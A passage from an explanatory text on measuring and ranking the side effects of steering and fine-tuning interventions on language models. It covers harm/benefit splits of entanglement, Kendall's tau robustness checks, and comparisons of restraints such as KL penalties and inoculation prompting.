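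Siu and colleagues also divide each method's success on its target behavior by its entanglement. This ratio can favor methods that barely change the target behavior. For example, a run that gains 1 point of agreeableness with an entanglement of 0.1 has a ratio of 10, while a run that gains 30 points with an entanglement of 6 has a ratio of 5. In their experiments on reducing bias, one method had ratios above 7 for two models even though it changed the bias very little. Comparing methods at the same uptake is more useful.

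### Separating harm from benefit

Because the formula squares every change, an improvement raises entanglement just as a deterioration does. If agreeableness training also makes the assistant more careful with facts, the developer would not want to count that against it. Siu and colleagues therefore split the total in two:

Entanglement² = Harm² + Benefit²

The harm score uses only changes for the worse, and the benefit score uses only changes for the better. Both are still divided by n. The political test was left out because neither direction is better. Of the 990 remaining changes, 515 (52%) were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, so they made up 84.3% of the squared entanglement.

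The 84.3% harmful share depends partly on the choice of experiments. One of the three interventions removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and it did by far the most damage, especially to social behaviors such as sycophancy. Recalculating from the published table without that intervention gives about 78%. The share also varies widely between tests. When refusals were removed, only 30% of the squared change in honesty and factual accuracy was harmful, so a developer who tried to minimize total entanglement on those tests would mostly prevent improvements.

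Some of the rankings changed when Siu and colleagues measured harm alone instead of entanglement. The intervention that caused the most entanglement also caused the most harm in five of the seven groups of side effects. For two of the three interventions, the steering methods that caused the most and least entanglement also caused the most and least harm. Siu and colleagues attribute the changes to near-ties.

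### Checking whether a ranking holds

A developer can test a ranking with answers that the models have already given, so the check requires no further training.

1. Compare the methods at the same uptake and record their ranking, using a judge, battery, cut-off and summary score chosen in advance.
2. Leave out one test at a time and rank the methods again.
3. Go back to the full battery and replace the judge, then restore the original judge and move the cut-offs.
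4. Resample the questions a thousand times, using the bootstrap described earlier.
5. Give the tests random weights and repeat that a thousand times too.

*Kendall's τ* measures how closely each new ranking matches the original. It takes every pair of methods and compares their order in the two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Five methods make ten pairs, so if two pairs change order, τ is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A swap between the two worst methods lowers τ as much as a swap between the two best, so the developer should also report how often the same method comes first. The developer should report both figures separately for each kind of change, because a single average would hide the fact that a ranking stays the same across a thousand new sets of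 questions but changes with the judge.

Version A of the study assistant has a weighted mean of 6 under any weights. Version B has a lower mean as long as false agreement gets less than 40% to 45% of the total weight, with the exact limit depending on how the other two behaviors share the rest. Equal weights give false agreement a third, so version B has the lower mean in that case. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, version B has the lower mean about 67% of the time. This supports a mild preference for version B, though a developer who cares most about honesty could reasonably disagree.

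The results of Kaczér and colleagues can illustrate the effect of leaving out tests. The calculation below ranks the four restraints from 1 (best) to 4 on each of the five measures in the earlier table and adds up the ranks. Uptake is one of the measures because it differed between these runs.

| Measures included | KL penalty | Preventive steering | Inoculation prompting | Random retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
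| All five | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Without general misalignment | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Without uptake | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Without incoherence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Without Faroese | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Without mathematics | 8 | 8 | 11 | 13 |

The KL penalty has the best total, but it remains the sole winner in only one of the five smaller test batteries. Without the coherence test, all four methods tie. Adding the arithmetic task with all four operators rotated, which the KL penalty prevented the model from learning, would put preventive steering first. Ranks are also a crude summary, because a half-point gap in medical uptake counts as much as a 50-point gap in mathematics. This total is therefore not a sound basis for choosing a restraint.

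Published checks of this kind are rare, and none appears to cover a sweep of λ or the retain-mix ratio on an ordinary personality trait. The most thorough example of changing the questions comes from activation steering, where Ong and colleagues built their full table of side effects twice, using a separate half of the prompts each time. The rank correlation between the two tables was 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. Among the 100 largest effects, the direction of the change almost always matched.

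The order of the side effects was more reproducible than their size. Differences in side effects between kinds of prompt, such as coding requests and emotional conversations, were much less reproducible. For the smallest model, the correlation between the two halves fell to 0.28 once the researchers subtracted each side effect's average over all prompts. Sixteen prompts of each kind were evidently too few to show where a side effect was strongest. A developer looking for context-dependent side effects needs many more.

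A ranking can also keep its winner while the rest of the order changes. Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to Qwen models of different sizes, ranked the methods by their ratio of success to entanglement, and described the ranking as stable. In their published ratios, the same method came first in both the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models for each of the three behaviors they steered. But Kendall's τ between the two full rankings is 0.8 for refusal, 0.4 for hallucination and 0.2 for bias. If a developer could not use the winning method for bias, the smaller model's ranking would be almost no help in choosing among the others.
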